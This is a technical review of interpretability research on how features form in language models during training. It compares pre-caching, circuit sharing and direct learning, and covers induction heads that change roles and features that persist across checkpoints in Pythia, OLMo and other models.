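These terms are the direct, pre-cached and shared signals relative to $r_1$. If the first prediction did not depend on $r_1$, the first term would be zero, but the other two would still change $\theta$ and therefore $r_1$.

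The shared part is a very broad category. It contains the signal from every other position, including signal that would count as pre-caching there.

### Training a model without pre-caching

The idea of separating these signals comes from Wu and colleagues. They imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters, and write the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}L_j$$

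The terms with $j=i$ train each position for its own prediction, and those with $j>i$ train it for later predictions. Myopic training drops the second group. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same two-way split and points out that both signals shape a single hidden state, so it must serve both purposes. Neither work treats circuit sharing as a separate source.

Wu and colleagues first tested myopic training on a task designed to need pre-caching. The model receives random numbers $x_n$ and has to output

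$$y_n = z_n\sum_{m=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-m}) + (1-z_n)x_n$$

where $z_n$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ is no help there, but it saves later positions from having to compute ten sines at once. With $p=0.3$, a normally trained two-layer transformer reached a loss of 0.0030 and a myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Normal training still did far better with $p=0.01$ (0.096 compared with 1.10), although about 90% of the sines would then never be needed.

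The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. After training on web passages, a model with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got most of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model purely for immediate prediction but gave it the normal model's hidden states for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later predictions seems to raise the normal model's loss on present ones by only about 0.02. They conclude that small language models mostly form "breadcrumbs", which are features that help with the present prediction and happen to help with later ones too.

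The gap between normal and myopic training widened with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But the experiments started from finished Pythia models, which already contained any features that pre-caching had built. The gap therefore doesn't show what a large model would fail to learn if its training were myopic from the start.

### Removing each route in toy tasks

Rofin and colleagues combined myopic training with *m*-untied training, which removes circuit sharing by using one set of parameters before position *m* and another from there on. Later positions can still attend to what the first set has computed. When the two methods are combined, nothing after position *m* can affect the first set of parameters.

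The experiments used two tasks in which a feature has no immediate use for the first part of a sequence. In Majority, the first ten tokens are random, and the next ten come from whichever tokens were most frequent among them. The feature is "the most frequent token so far", which a single attention head can compute by averaging. In Conditioned Majority, the last ten tokens come from those that most often followed the token A. The feature is "preceded by A", and the model needs a two-layer circuit like the one for induction to do the task.

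The table shows how often two-layer models got the first non-random token right, averaged over ten seeds.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 99% |
| Without sharing across position 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Without pre-caching | 100% | 76% |
| Without either | 96% | 76% |

In both tasks, probes read the feature from the random tokens least reliably when the models had neither route, and restoring either one helped. So each route can support a feature where it has no immediate use, but circuit sharing can't always replace pre-caching. "Preceded by A" doesn't help with the immediate prediction at any position, so without pre-caching the model has no position at which to learn it, and circuit sharing has nothing to transfer.

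These interventions are imprecise. Myopic training blocks signals between all positions, and for any one position, many of those signals count as shared. Untying the parameters doubles their number and removes sharing only between the two parts of the sequence. The experiments can show that a route matters somewhere in the model, but to study one feature at one position, Rofin and colleagues needed a measure that leaves training unchanged.

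### Measuring how each route moves a feature

Let $w$ be the direction of a feature, which the researchers find by training a probe on the finished model. If $\theta^*$ stands for the finished model's parameters, the feature mismatch at an earlier point in training is

$$R(\theta) = \tfrac12\big(w\cdot r_\theta(x) - w\cdot r_{\theta^*}(x)\big)^2$$

This is zero when the feature has the same value on input $x$ as it will have at the end. Each training step changes the parameters by some amount, and $u_c$ is the part of that change due to route $c$. The influence of the route at that step is

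$$I_c = -\nabla_\theta R\cdot u_c$$

A positive influence moves the feature towards its final form and a negative one moves it away. The minus sign is needed because $u_c$ is the step that training actually takes. Rofin and colleagues' definition has no minus sign because it uses the gradient, which points the opposite way. But their formula for the Adam optimizer uses the actual step, so substituting it into their definition as written would reverse the sign. They also interpret positive results as helping the feature.

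Suppose the feature's value is 0.2 now and 1.0 in the finished model, so the mismatch is 0.32. If the pre-cached part of a step raises the value by 0.01 and the shared part raises it by 0.03, their influences are 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. The predicted fall in the mismatch is the sum of the two, 0.032, and the actual fall is 0.0312.

Since the mismatch is zero at the end of training, adding up all the influences approximately recovers the mismatch at the start:

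$$R(\theta_0)\approx\sum_t\big(I_{\text{direct}}(t)+I_{\text{pre-cached}}(t)+I_{\text{shared}}(t)\big)$$

The approximation is accurate only if the steps are small. It is also less accurate because Rofin and colleagues measure the mismatch on a different batch of text at each step.

Adam, the optimizer they used, complicates the split. It doesn't follow the current gradient but takes a step of

$$-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}\,\hat m$$

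where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients and $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares. The average $\hat m$ splits neatly into three, but $\hat v$ does not, because the square of a sum contains products of different routes. Rofin and colleagues keep a separate $\hat m$ for each route and use the same $\hat v$ for all three, so that the parts add up to exactly the step taken. But if the shared gradient for some parameter is large, $\hat v$ is large too, and the direct part of the step shrinks. Influence is therefore a way of dividing up what happened in one run. It doesn't predict what would have happened without one of the routes.

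The choice between gradients and optimizer updates can matter a lot. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) found that updates mix signals from different times, parameters and tasks, and can hide a match with probe directions that is clear in the gradients. But accounting for how the parameters changed requires the updates.

The method also needs two training runs. The probe directions and final feature values don't exist until training ends, and storing every gradient until then would take an enormous amount of disk space. So Rofin and colleagues train the model once, fit the probes, and then train it again with the same initial parameters, data order and random seed, computing the influences during the second run.

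In the Majority task, the influence on the feature during the random tokens came mostly through shared parameters. This changed at exactly the tenth token, where the feature becomes useful for the next prediction. This is probably the clearest example of a by-product, because the task's solution is simple enough to see that later positions don't need the earlier results and can average over the original tokens themselves.

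For Conditioned Majority, pre-caching was responsible for the feature in models without sharing across position 10, as expected, but the normal models showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared signal from the second part of the sequence led the normal models to learn a less robust shortcut.

### Board squares that don't affect the next move

Othello is a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Transformers trained only on lists of moves learn to represent the board, although a single next move rarely depends on all of it. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about 5 million games of random legal moves. They call an occupied square useful at a given moment if flipping its disc would change which moves are legal next.

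Probes worked better on useful squares than on useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The researchers then measured influence for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence summed over training.

| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
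| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning clearly helped build the representation of useful squares, but its influence on useless squares was indistinguishable from zero. The model still learned the useless squares because the other two routes had a positive influence on them. Rofin and colleagues use this result to reconcile earlier findings that Othello models represent the whole board with later findings that these models distinguish poorly between boards with the same legal moves.

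On average, the features for useless squares are mostly, but not purely, by-products of sharing. The midpoints of the intervals for these squares are about −1.0 for direct learning, 1.8 for pre-caching and 6.4 for sharing. Sharing accounts for most of the total, but the positive pre-cached influence means that predictions at later moves also shaped these features. This makes sense, since a disc that doesn't matter now may matter three moves later.

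The large shared influence is also weaker evidence for by-products than it looks. In a 60-move game, the direct part comes from one prediction, while the shared part includes signal from all the other positions, so the shared part would probably be large for almost any feature the model computes throughout the game. It could also come from pre-caching at other positions, in which case the model would have learned the feature for later use rather than because it was immediately useful elsewhere.

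Because the gradient is a sum, researchers could split the shared part further, into signal from positions where the square is useful and signal from all other positions. If nearly all of a feature's influence came from positions where it is useful, and removing the feature at the position in question had no effect on any later prediction, that would be strong evidence that the feature is a by-product there. Rofin and colleagues don't report such a split.

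All the Othello numbers come from a single seed, so the intervals can only reflect variation within one run. The intervals are also wide, and the one for direct influence on useless squares includes values as large as most of those in the interval for pre-caching, so a modest direct contribution is still possible. Plots of individual squares over the game were noisy, and the balance between routes was unstable.

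Removing pre-caching through myopic training had a more obvious effect. Training was much less stable, the model never reached the normal model's performance, and its representation of the board was far weaker.

### Grammar and position in short stories

Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers, with ten seeds, on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Normal models reached an average loss of 2.53, and myopic ones 3.29. The difference of 0.76 means the normal models typically gave the right token about twice as much probability as the myopic ones did.

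Probes for grammar still worked about equally well on both. They covered the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations, such as whether a word is a subject. Direct influence on these features was larger than pre-cached influence in all four layers, and the researchers conclude that models can learn simple syntax without pre-caching.

However, this doesn't settle the case of plurality at "to". The tests cover the grammar of the current word, which helps to predict the next one. For example, if "to" is a preposition, a noun phrase is likely to follow. Plurality at "to" is information about an earlier word and has almost no immediate use there, so its presence is much more likely to depend on pre-caching or sharing.

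One feature, how far through the story a token is, behaved differently. The models came to represent this even though a token's position in the excerpt doesn't reveal it, since the excerpts start at random points. Pre-caching influenced the feature more than direct learning did in the second and third layers, but less in the first and slightly less in the fourth.

The difference in loss is over six times as large as the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2's design. The TinyStories models were much smaller and trained for only 1,000 steps, but the two versions of myopic training may also differ. Wu and colleagues block the gradient before it reaches the earlier position's hidden state but let it train the weights that turn this state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it at the keys and values themselves, so later predictions wouldn't train those weights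 either. If so, their myopic models were also trained less to read earlier positions, and part of the higher loss would come from that rather than from missing pre-cached features.

### Dating each route

The summed influences don't show when each route acted. A route with a total influence of 5 could have acted evenly throughout training or only in the last tenth of it. But the method computes the influence at every step, so plotting these values shows when each route starts to act on a feature.

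Rofin and colleagues did this for a feature that represents position in the story. Pre-caching had little effect on the feature at first but began to contribute partway through training, which they take as a hint that a circuit using the feature was developing. Pre-caching depends on a later position reading from the feature's position, so the point in training when it starts to contribute is an estimate of when that reading begins to shape the feature.

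Probing checkpoints to date a feature can't show how much each route contributed, because a probe measures only the combined result of all three. Suppose a feature's mismatch falls by 2 in each third of training. Direct learning could account for the whole drop, or it could contribute 2, 1 and 0 while pre-caching contributes 0, 1 and 2. The probe's accuracy would follow the same curve in both cases. If one route reduced the mismatch while another increased it by the same amount, the checkpoints would show no change.

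A low pre-cached influence is not enough to show that a feature is a by-product, because influence is proportional to the feature's remaining distance from its final value. The same change in the feature therefore counts for more early in training than late. If parameter sharing has almost finished building a feature before any later head reads it, pre-caching will have hardly any influence, even if the finished model depends on the feature at that position.

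A bigger problem is that the direction $w$ comes from the finished model, but a feature's direction can change during training, as it does for most features in Pythia. If a model first represents plurality along one direction and later along another, the analysis may count the signal that built the early version as zero or even negative. Each route would then seem to start acting later than it did. Researchers could check this by repeating the analysis with $w$ taken from an earlier checkpoint.

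### An approximation for finished models

Repeating the training of a large model is usually too expensive. Rofin and colleagues therefore propose a substitute that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature at position $i$ and measure how much the model's predictions change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, the ratio of later to immediate effects is

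$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

They show that this approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence under several assumptions. These include that the model predicts the data perfectly, so any change in its predictions increases the loss, and that the change to the feature is small enough for a linear approximation.

The proof also simplifies how the parameters respond to a gradient. The influence of route $c$ is proportional to $w^\top K\,\nabla_r L_c$, where the matrix $K$ describes how a gradient at $r$ changes $r$ after a step on the parameters. The proof treats $K$ as a single number, which cancels from the ratio. This is valid if $K$ only rescales $w$, but in general a gradient in another direction can also move the feature.

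A fine-tuning experiment suggests that a model can acquire a trait without the part of the gradient along the trait's direction. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) trained a model on data that makes it express an "evil" trait, while removing that part of the gradient at every layer and token. The model still scored 89.6 for the trait, compared with 90.0 when the gradient was left alone. That part of the gradient can affect the trait, though, since forcing it to oppose the trait lowered the score to 0.5.

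Even if all the assumptions held, $Q$ would apply only near the finished model. It indicates which predictions would help restore the feature if someone damaged it now. A feature could have formed through direct learning earlier in training and have a high $Q$ now because later positions have come to use it.

Rofin and colleagues calculated $Q$ for features found by a sparse autoencoder in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they took texts that activated it strongly, set the feature to zero at the token where it was strongest, and tracked the predictions over the next ten tokens. The highest ratio was 13,711, for a feature related to class and method definitions in code. The lowest was 0.002, for one related to scripts and stylesheets in HTML or CSS, and a feature for the article "An" had a ratio of 0.011. Ratios in the thousands probably result more from a tiny immediate effect than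 from a huge later one.

Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common at both extremes of $Q$. One standard deviation in the logarithm of $Q$ corresponded to a factor of about 5 for these features and 3.4 for the rest. Language models wrote the feature descriptions and sorted them into the two groups, so some labels may be wrong. The researchers also steered the model with individual features while it generated text. Steering with high-$Q$ features produced more code and punctuation than average, but steering with low-$Q$ features did not.

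These results can't identify by-products of sharing, because $Q$ compares only the other two routes. The researchers also discarded 1,819 of the 16,384 features because removing them had little effect on the predictions, and a pure by-product would be in that group. A remaining feature could still be a by-product at some positions without $Q$ showing it. For example, the feature for plural subjects might be strongest at "keys", where it is useful, and $Q$ would not reflect whether it has any use at "to".

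### Does pre-caching mean planning ahead?

Models' hidden states often contain information about tokens several places ahead, and pre-caching is one possible explanation. Rofin and colleagues tested this by training linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma's residual stream. If pre-cached features were responsible, the maps should rely most on features with a high $Q$, but the correlation between reliance and $Q$ was negative. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

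The result suggests that pre-caching is not the main source of this predictability. But a pre-cached feature need not help predict any particular token ahead of time. For example, a feature for an open bracket may be useful only in combination with words the model hasn't read yet. The linear maps would miss such a feature, and so would a definition like the one in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), which requires a feature's direction to point to a specific future token.

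A feature can also help predict both the next token and later ones. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". In Qwen-3 models, features for "accountant" are active at "is" and help the model predict "an" rather than "a". Removing them made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes. These features represent a word two tokens ahead, but they also improve the very next prediction, so direct learning alone could have produced them. We therefore can't infer which route produced a feature from how far in advance the model represents a word.

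The clearest evidence that earlier positions affect words much further ahead comes from rhyme. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the activations at a single token near the end of a poem's first line changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and some of the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious. They found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even the large models rarely choose the intervening words to fit it.

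How far ahead models carry information also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, models trained on text from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, unlike the models trained to find paths. Such experiments show what trained models can do with early information, but not whether they learned to store it because of the training signal from later predictions, which is what pre-caching means.

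### Tracing the routes in larger models

Rofin and colleagues traced influence in models with at most six layers. For each chosen position and layer, the method has to repeat the whole training run, with extra gradient calculations at every step. Even for the small Othello model, they lacked the computing power to cover every square and move.

Chen and colleagues have done the closest work at Pythia's scale, but their influence scores don't distinguish between routes, since a training sequence could help a head through any of them. They checked the scores by retraining Pythia models on altered data. They also scored training data for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but didn't retrain those models. A comparable check for routes would block one route for part of training and test whether the feature changes as that route's influence predicts.

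Researchers may not need to repeat an entire run. Chen and colleagues restarted some of their Pythia runs from public checkpoints, and that could work here too. Number agreement appears in Pythia-410M between steps 512 and 2000, about 1% of training. Researchers could repeat only this part and use step 2000 as the target, which would also reduce the problem of directions that turn later. They would miss any signal from before step 512, when the subject's number may already be readable, as it was in Pythia-6.9B.

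More computing power would not solve the problem of correlates, because influence depends only on the direction $w$, not its label. If a probe for plurality at "to" has actually learned to detect a copy of the word "keys", the method will trace how the model learned to copy that word. Unlike plurality, the copied word is useful for the next prediction, so a strong direct influence on the supposed plural feature would be a reason to doubt the probe before concluding anything about where plurality came from.

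## Does a feature keep the role it had when it formed?

Tracing the training signal can show how a model came to represent plurality at "to", but the finished model may use that feature differently or not use it at all. When a feature appears in Pythia at step 1000, over 99% of training is still to come, and during that time later layers can start or stop reading from the feature, and the feature itself can change. The step at which a feature first appears is therefore evidence about why it formed, but not about why it persists or what it does in the finished model.

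### Different heads take over induction

To find out whether the same attention heads carry out induction throughout training, Xu scored every head separately at each checkpoint of Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. All three models had induction heads early in training and still had some at the end, but they were mostly not the same heads. If $F$ is the set of heads at the first checkpoint where any head passed the threshold of 50, and $E$ is the set in the finished model, their overlap is the Jaccard index:

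$$J = \frac{|F \cap E|}{|F \cup E|}$$

The index is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no heads. It was 0.33 for both Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 for OLMoE. Other thresholds between 30 and 100 gave values from 0.2 to 0.5.

A low index can also mean that new heads joined and none left, as happened in OLMo 1B. In the other two models, strong induction heads lost the pattern. The two heads that scored highest at first in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. In Pythia-1B, L5·H7 at first scored almost the same as L4·H4 but fell from 164 to about 50, while L7·H0, which was not an induction head at first, reached 113.

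Each final circuit has only a few heads, so a single head can change the index a lot. The figure for OLMo 1B is also doubtful. Xu dates the model's first induction heads to about 10 billion tokens and finds that two of the three final heads had passed the threshold by then, so the index should be 0.67 if no head dropped out.

By contrast, every head that became an attention sink remained one. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia-1B and by even more in the other two models.

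### What former induction heads do

A head that no longer attends like an induction head may still contribute to induction. Xu tested this by setting the output of chosen heads to zero and measuring how often the model still completed a repeated pair of random tokens correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Heads removed | What they became | First checkpoint with induction heads | Finished model |
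|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Three early induction heads | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia-1B | Final induction heads | – | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE | All early heads that dropped out | Sinks or duplicate-token heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE | L10·H2 only | Attention sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE | L6·H1 only | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE | L3·H15 only | Always a duplicate-token head | – | −3.2 |

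The heads that became sinks no longer mattered for induction. L6·H1 still mattered after it became a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to that token's earlier occurrence. This difference appears within OLMoE, so differences between models can't explain it.

Xu explains that finding the earlier occurrence is a step in induction, so L6·H1 changed roles within the same circuit. L3·H15 supports this, because it never attended like an induction head, yet removing it did about as much damage. Removing random heads from the same layer lowered performance by only about 0.5 points. But the ablations don't show how duplicate-token heads help, and the standard circuit relies on a previous-token head instead.

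The finished models complete only 4% to 5% of these sequences correctly, so a loss of 3.1 points is more than half of their correct answers. At the first checkpoint, removing the early heads lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so accuracy on this test must have been at least 10% then and fallen later in training. The claim that induction persists is based on attention patterns, and a test with random tokens can't show whether the models also got worse at repeating phrases in ordinary text.

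Xu had only one training run of each model, and only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads. Other runs would probably lose different heads, and those heads might take on different roles.

### The method can outlast its parts

Tigges and colleagues had already seen heads replace each other in Pythia-160M. One head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head stopped acting as one towards the end of training, just as another head started. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

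They then checked whether Pythia models still identified indirect objects in the same way after such changes. The models do this in three steps: some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and a last group promotes the remaining name. For each step, they measured the effect of removing the relevant heads as a share of the effect of removing every component that could have done that job. In all the models tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50% and showed no dramatic shifts when individual heads changed. Because they selected whichever heads did the job at each checkpoint, the result shows that the method was stable, but not that the same heads kept carrying it out. Larger models tended to keep the same components for longer.

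Attention heads can also switch to a different mechanism during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. A function-vector head summarizes the task illustrated by a prompt's examples, such as naming a country's capital. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models, and many of these heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. Induction is probably not essential, though, since the Hapax models developed similar abilities on time with very few induction heads.

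### Features that take turns

Features can also gain and lose importance while what they respond to stays the same. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each crosscoder feature contributed to number agreement at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M. For a sentence $x$ and a version $\tilde x$ with the opposite grammatical number, the contribution of feature $i$ at checkpoint $\theta$ is roughly

$$\big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m(a^\theta(x))}{\partial f_i(x)}$$

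where $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb. The first factor is the same at every checkpoint, so any change in the contribution must come from the second, which depends on how the checkpoint represents the feature and on what later layers do with it.

Three different features were the largest contributor at different points in training. One was the feature for compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk", and the other two mark the end of such phrases. One of those two is more accurate than the other, so part of this change may be a better detector replacing a rougher one. The crosscoder could also have split a single, gradually changing detector into several features. The ablations don't settle this, because they removed groups of features rather than these three one at a time.

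A feature can also regain importance after losing it. In Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found a feature for the word fragment "man" that had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion.

### Fifty features that persist

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for persistence in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints. They matched features between neighboring checkpoints if their activations on the same text correlated at 0.5 or higher. They call a feature a persistent carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger.

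Of these, 73% and 59% were already present at step 1000. These shares are partly a result of the definition, since a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't be present at four of the six checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also report that if carriers must be present at all six, all those in Pythia-160M date from step 1000 or earlier, which has to be true because step 1000 is the first checkpoint.

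The researchers tested whether the carriers matter by removing all of them at once from the four layers and measuring the increase in loss. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of two other kinds of feature. The first kind, like the carriers, was active wherever many narrower features were active, but it was less persistent. The second was active about as often as the carriers but had no narrower features under it.

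| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent, with narrower features under them | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| No narrower features under them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The values are in nats, with 95% confidence intervals. In Pythia-410M, the carriers clearly matter more than the less persistent features. In Pythia-160M, the intervals overlap a lot, so the evidence that persistence itself matters is weaker. The first comparison also didn't match the features by how often they are active, and removing more active features should do more damage.

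In a further ablation, Stecher and colleagues split the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 32 with clear labels, such as features for word endings or for "However" at the start of a sentence, raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19, which respond mostly to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and separators in web pages, raised it by 0.91. The researchers argue that the result still holds without these 19 features, but almost no effect is left when they are excluded. The lasting features that matter in this model therefore seem mostly to handle odd characters rather than grammar or meaning. The interval for the 19 is very wide, from 0.06 to 2.55, which suggests that a few passages account for much of the increase.

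By the end of training, 64% of the active features in Pythia-160M were linked to a carrier, directly or through other features. These links mean that the features are active on overlapping sets of tokens, not that one feature's value is computed from another's, so the figure alone doesn't show that carriers are central to the model's structure.

Predicting which features will last is also hard. Given a future carrier and another feature, a classifier that used only activations at step 1000 could identify the carrier about four times in five. But of the 37 features it ranked as most likely to become carriers, only 4 did.

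The text that the carriers respond to settled much earlier than the directions that represent them in the model. Replacing the carriers' final directions with those from step 1000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. So a feature can keep responding to the same text while the rest of the model comes to read it along a different direction. The early directions may still have been useful at step 1000, because the later layers may have been reading from them then.

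### Why estimates of persistence differ

Fifty features are only about 2% of the 2,408 active in the finished Pythia-160M. By contrast, Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features in the same model last for over 60% of the checkpoints they studied. The methods probably explain much of the difference. A crosscoder's shared dictionary makes features more likely to appear persistent, whereas each failed match between separate autoencoders looks like one feature dying and another appearing.

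The count of 51 carriers is also much lower than the other survival figures in Stecher and colleagues' paper imply. They report that 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1000 in Pythia-160M survived to the end, which would be about 340 of the 3,198 features active at that step. The gap may exist because carriers, as they mention elsewhere, are also at the top of the hierarchy of broad and narrow features. If so, 51 is not an estimate of how many features persist.

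Features can also disappear from the measurements because the autoencoder fails. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, although the model's loss kept improving. The activations had concentrated in a few dimensions, and the autoencoder could no longer reconstruct them properly. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data didn't help. This layer has no persistent carriers, but that is weak evidence that the model stopped representing the same properties there.

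A feature can persist even when the attention head that writes it is replaced, since a new head can write the same information along the same direction. The best evidence for change during training concerns individual heads and how much a feature contributes to a task, while what features respond to and the overall method of solving simple tasks have the best evidence for persistence.

### A temporary strategy that shares parts with a lasting one

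A component's role can change even if the component itself does not. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) showed this in small transformers with two layers of attention heads. The task resembles the earlier one with handwritten characters, but each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can either copy the label from the context or store it in its weights.

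The models first learned to copy labels from the context, using an ordinary induction circuit. Later this ability faded, and they relied on remembered labels, but only those that also appeared in the context. To see which strategy a model preferred, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context and checked whether it gave the swapped label, which indicates copying, or the original, which indicates memory.

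The change happened almost entirely in the first layer. At first, its heads attended from each label to the character before it, so the label's position held information about that character. Later they attended from each label to itself, and the researchers believe they then supplied information about the character that usually goes with that label. In both cases, the induction heads in the second layer attended to the label that matched the final character and copied it. They became part of a different strategy because their input changed. Inserting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints barely changed the models' behavior, except at the very start of training.

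The two strategies also help each other form. When the researchers assigned labels at random in each sequence, so that only copying could work, the model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a model that had finished normal training. That layer had once been part of a copying circuit, so they repeated the test with second layers from models that could only ever use remembered labels. These also helped, but only when taken from the middle of training, after about 10 to 32 million sequences. Earlier layers were not developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialized.

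The strategies also compete. Once a model had fully learned to use remembered labels, copying never appeared, even when the researchers switched to data that allowed it. Singh and colleagues borrow the term "coopetition" for this mixture of cooperation and competition, and describe it by adding a fourth vector to the earlier model of three:

$$L = \big(\lVert M_{\text{copy}} - M_{\text{copy}}^*\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert M_{\text{recall}} - M_{\text{recall}}^*\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert \mathbf a\otimes\mathbf d\rVert^2$$

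Here $M_{\text{copy}}$ is $\mathbf a\otimes\mathbf b\otimes\mathbf c$ and $M_{\text{recall}}$ is $\mathbf d\otimes\mathbf b\otimes\mathbf c$, so copying and recall share $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, and stars mark the correct values. In the simulation, $\mathbf d$ has 160 entries and the others have 20, so $\mathbf d$ takes longer to learn and copying appears first. But even perfect copying only reduces the first factor to $\mu$, so the model can still lower the loss by learning $\mathbf d$. As $\mathbf d$ grows, the last term pushes $\mathbf a$ back to zero, and copying disappears.

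If $\mu$ is zero, copying works as well as remembering, and it should last because it forms first. The researchers tested this prediction by making copying easier. The context normally contains a different drawing of the matching character. When they used the identical drawing instead, copying persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model, though fading is much slower in larger models anyway.

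Copying forms quickly here partly because the model is already developing components for the later strategy. Because copying appears first, the order of appearance alone would make it look like a step towards that strategy. These are small models trained on an artificial task, so it is unclear how often this happens in language models.

### Leftovers of training

In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra, a co-author of *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, argues that some structures may remain in a finished model after they have lost their use. She thinks this is plausible because language models change so much during training, from predicting common word sequences to showing more linguistic patterns. Structures from early training could survive and look important to someone who studies only the finished model.

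In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. She says preventing these neurons from forming improves performance, even though they look essential.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tested whether such neurons are leftovers in ResNet-50, a common image classifier. They measured a neuron's selectivity by

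$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is its average activation for its favorite class and $\mu_{rest}$ is the average for all other classes. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data and fell again over the next few. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage during this period than later, although removing random neurons was always worse.

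They then added a penalty on selectivity in those layers. A strong penalty applied from the start clearly lowered final accuracy, but the same penalty applied from the second pass onwards had little effect. The neurons therefore seem useful at the beginning and dispensable afterwards, as one would expect of a leftover. This also qualifies Saphra's example, since preventing the neurons from forming can lower accuracy if the penalty is strong enough.

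The networks slowly recovered when Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty on selectivity after the first few passes through the training data, so early selectivity helps but is not essential. A strong penalty might also disrupt a new network whatever it targets. Rewarding selectivity early in training was harmful too. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would show how much of the damage is specific to selectivity.

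The same design could separate leftovers from other kinds of feature in language models.

| Suppressed from the start | Suppressed only later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | A leftover that was once useful |
| Harmless | Harmless | A side effect that was never needed |
| Harmful | Harmful | Still in use, or other parts have come to depend on it |
| Harmless | Harmful | It gained a use later, or the model could have managed without it |

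Suppressing a feature while training continues is a better test of whether the model still needs it than removing it from the finished model, because the rest of the model has time to adapt. If performance falls at first but soon recovers, the model had probably adapted to the feature's presence without needing the information it carries. Experiments on BERT similarly varied the timing of a penalty on syntactic attention. Lasting suppression harmed the model's grammatical ability, so syntactic attention doesn't look like a mere leftover from earlier in training.

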